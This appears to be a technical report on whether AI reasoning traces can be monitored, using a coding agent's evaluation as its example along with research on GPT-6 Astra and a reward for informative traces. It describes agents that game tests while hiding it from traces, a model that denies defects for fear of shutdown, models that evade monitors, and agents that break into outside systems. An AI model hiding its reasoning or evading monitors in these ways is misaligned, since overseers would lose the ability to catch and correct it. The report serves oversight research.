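| Aims | Catch repairs that return stored answers, and explain to customers why the agent made each change |
| Properties | Monitorability for the first aim, faithfulness for the second |
| Scope | One version of the agent, on Python and Java repairs |
| Material | Raw traces and code edits |
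| Monitor | One fixed version, with one version of the criteria |
| Comparisons | Always passing the job, and reading the code without the trace |
| Trace and code → verdict | Supported: flagged 270 of 300 planted departures (86–93%) and 60 of 3,000 acceptable jobs |
| Added value of the trace | Unsupported: the monitor flagged 262 of the 300 without it |
| Agent → trace | Assumed: engineers could test it by planting a hint that changes the repair and checking whether the trace cites it |
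| Licensed | Holding flagged repairs for an engineer |
| Conditionally licensed | Showing customers the trace as the agent's reasons |
| Not licensed | Claiming that reading traces catches more departures than reading code |

The row on the trace's added value is not in the published template. In their example, Li and colleagues mark the link to the monitor as supported because the monitor scored 22 out of 22 against a baseline of 50%, and they mention the answer-only rule separately. A hurried reader could take "supported" to mean that the trace was useful, so it seems better to give that claim its own row.

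They expect newer models to make better monitors than their jury. But once a monitor might outperform people, the company can no longer certify it by checking its agreement with human labels, and would need evidence from running the code, such as results on hidden tests.

### Training that removes the admission

The statement covers one version of the agent. A new version may behave the same way but describe its behavior differently, which changes the monitor's recall even though the monitor itself is the same.

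Training can cause this directly. If developers penalise a model whenever its trace mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. OpenAI's 2025 coding experiment had already shown the danger of training against a monitor. Developers can also put pressure on traces by accident. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on GPT-6 Astra, this happened at Anthropic, and it may be why earlier Claude models had more control over what they wrote in their traces than OpenAI's models did.

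Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the shortcuts that are mentioned in the reasoning trace and 10% of those that aren't. If training raises the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned from 10% to 40%, the monitor's recall falls from 86.5% to 61%. The monitor also raises fewer flags, which the company could easily mistake for better behaviour.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

Developers might be able to push in the other direction. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues in October 2026, tests a reward for traces that help predict the output. The quantity to increase is the conditional mutual information:

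*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*)

Here *X* is the prompt, *Z* the trace and *O* the output. The formula measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. For each prompt *x*, the method samples *n* traces with their outputs and gives pair *i* this reward:

*r*ᵢ = [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))] / length of *o*ᵢ

The first term is high when the output is likely after its own trace. The second subtracts the log of the output's average likelihood after all the sampled traces. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other traces. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because its own trace would not help predict it.

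The method caps the reward so that training concentrates on the less informative traces. It also penalises the model if a given trace starts leading to different outputs than before, which discourages it from turning ordinary words into a private code. The method uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose traces had become less informative:

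- **Shortened traces.** They trained the larger gpt-oss model to write less, and its monitorability score on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%.
- **Pressure from a monitor.** A small Qwen model had learned to pass visible tests without solving the problem, and to keep this out of its trace. The training reduced such cheating from 86.3% of programs to 26.6%. A monitor's recall on the remaining cheats rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and its false-alarm rate from 2.9% to 3.9%.
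- **Documents about monitoring.** Another copy of the gpt-oss model acted as a customer-support assistant. It had learned from invented documents to hide product defects and that developers might shut it down if a monitor noticed. Denials of real defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and recall on the remaining denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The Qwen model is the closest to the coding agent. Out of 1,000 programs, the monitor would have missed about 851 cheats before the training and 167 after it. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheats that remained, so the company couldn't rely on its verdicts alone.

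Longer traces don't explain the Qwen result. When the researchers rewarded length instead, the traces grew about as long, but recall reached only 3.9%. Removing copies of the final answer from the traces made little difference. The training also helped with models that hadn't been degraded. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting unsafe answers rose from 64% to 75%.

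Extending the method to agents that take many steps would take a lot of compute, because it has to score alternative continuations. Anwar and colleagues have not established how well the gains would hold up against determined evasion. The method also can't make a model write down reasoning that has no bearing on its output, or make a poor monitor interpret a clear trace correctly.

### What newer models leave unwritten

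A reasoning trace can become less useful even if nobody penalises it, because a more capable model needs to write down less of its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a person would need to answer questions that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. That time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

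AISI's more recent tests suggest a much larger jump. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. At the rate of growth Redwood Research reported, an increase of that size would take nearly three years, though the two groups used different questions.

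*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports AISI's overall finding that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技. In one simulated test where the monitor read only the models' actions, recent models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, got past it more often than earlier models did.

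These tests measured what models can do under particular conditions. Mythos 5.2 was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to act in 64% of the runs. Models also have difficulty keeping specified content out of traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

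### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI acknowledged in its September 2026 *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning trace. People disagree about what caused the decline in monitorability and how much it matters.

Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI and had led the 2025 proposal to monitor traces, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence rather than to pressure on the trace or changes in architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also pointed to the more complex settings in which models now work, where their private reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

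Critics focused on recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model process the same text several times before it writes the next token. A fixed number of layers limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and running text through the layers again relaxes that limit. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, reacting to early reports, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He mainly worried that developers would extend the technique until models hardly needed written reasoning. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That greatly weakens the more alarming reports, but a modest effect is still possible.

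*Astra is hard to monitor*, which collects these exchanges, accepts that OpenAI used only a little recurrent depth but argues that the fall is too large to be explained by ordinary gains in capability. Part of the evidence is AISI's September estimate, which already put Astra's unwritten mathematics at about 30 minutes. AISI had warned that this estimate might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the questions in training.

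OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave both sides some support in November. Better pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning. Later training and the use of text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI concluded that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. If so, abandoning recurrent depth would reduce the problem but not solve it.

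Whether Astra is safer overall is a separate dispute. OpenAI considers it better aligned than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. One objection in the commentary is that part of OpenAI's evidence for better alignment comes from reading Astra's traces. This matters because a drop in recall from 80% to 40% would also halve the number of flags, even if behaviour stayed the same. Evidence from actions alone is less exposed to this problem, and monitors of Astra's actions reportedly work better than before.

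Korbak also stressed that the monitors OpenAI uses in practice read both traces and actions, and that they still work reliably. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that even monitors that read both did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI notes that its worrying results came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. On present evidence, Astra may well misbehave less than Sol, but a clean trace from Astra is weaker evidence of good behaviour than one from Sol.

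### What to repeat for a new model

The company should run the test again whenever it changes the agent's model, the monitor's model, the criteria or the agent's main instructions. If it rents the agent's model, it should also retest when the summariser changes. The planted departures have to come from the new agent, since old traces can show only that the monitor still works on the old agent.

With 300 planted departures in each test, a fall in recall from 90% to 80% would be clear, while a fall to 87% could easily be chance. The company can get an earlier warning from its daily work. The file comparison finds altered tests regardless of what the trace contains, so engineers can count how many of the matching traces mention the change. If 90 of 100 did under the old model and only 60 of 100 do under the new one, the traces have become less informative, even if the total number of flags looks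 normal.

Engineers can also have the agent attempt a set of repairs with its written reasoning switched off. The more it solves, the less the company can assume that a departure would leave signs in the trace. This test isn't possible with every model. For example, OpenAI has not made Astra's mode without reasoning available to the public, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*.

A stronger agent may also require a stronger monitor. METR found that when monitors had no access to traces, an agent's chance of doing a forbidden task undetected seemed to depend on how capable it was relative to the monitor. If the traces have become less useful, the company may need to rely more on hidden tests or add an activation reader.

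### Publishing the results

Developers can run tests that their customers can't, which is one reason to ask them to publish the results. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, and under the European Union's code of practice, developers file this report with the EU's AI Office. A company choosing a model for its coding agent may never see that filing.

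Redwood Research wants companies to track how much their models can do without written reasoning, and notes that its own tests are cheap to run. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of most of the test sets from its monitorability suite, along with scoring code. Shared tests make results easier to compare, but published questions can end up in training data and inflate later scores, so outside evaluators also need some private questions of their own.

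The legal case rests on accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable at the expense of making it harder to scrutinize. They open with 2026 incidents in which agents built by leading companies broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, says the investigators relied heavily on traces. Without traces, a regulator might know what an agent did but have little evidence of why. Published test results could also help a court decide whether a developer knew, when it released a model, that its monitors might miss misconduct.

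However, before a court treated a reasoning trace as evidence of an agent's reasons, it would need evidence linking the trace to the model's computation, and Li and colleagues could not establish that link in their hint study. Disclosure also doesn't settle how much decline in monitorability is acceptable. OpenAI has promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but the commentary on Astra criticizes the company for not naming the limit. Several researchers, including some at OpenAI, want the leading developers to agree on a shared limit, so that none gains an advantage by making its models harder to monitor.

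A single monitorability score would be of limited use to the coding company. The company should ask its provider for recall on coding tasks with and without the trace, separate figures for raw traces and summaries, and the share of known shortcuts missing from the traces. It should also ask whether any stage of training penalised the content of the model's reasoning, even by accident.
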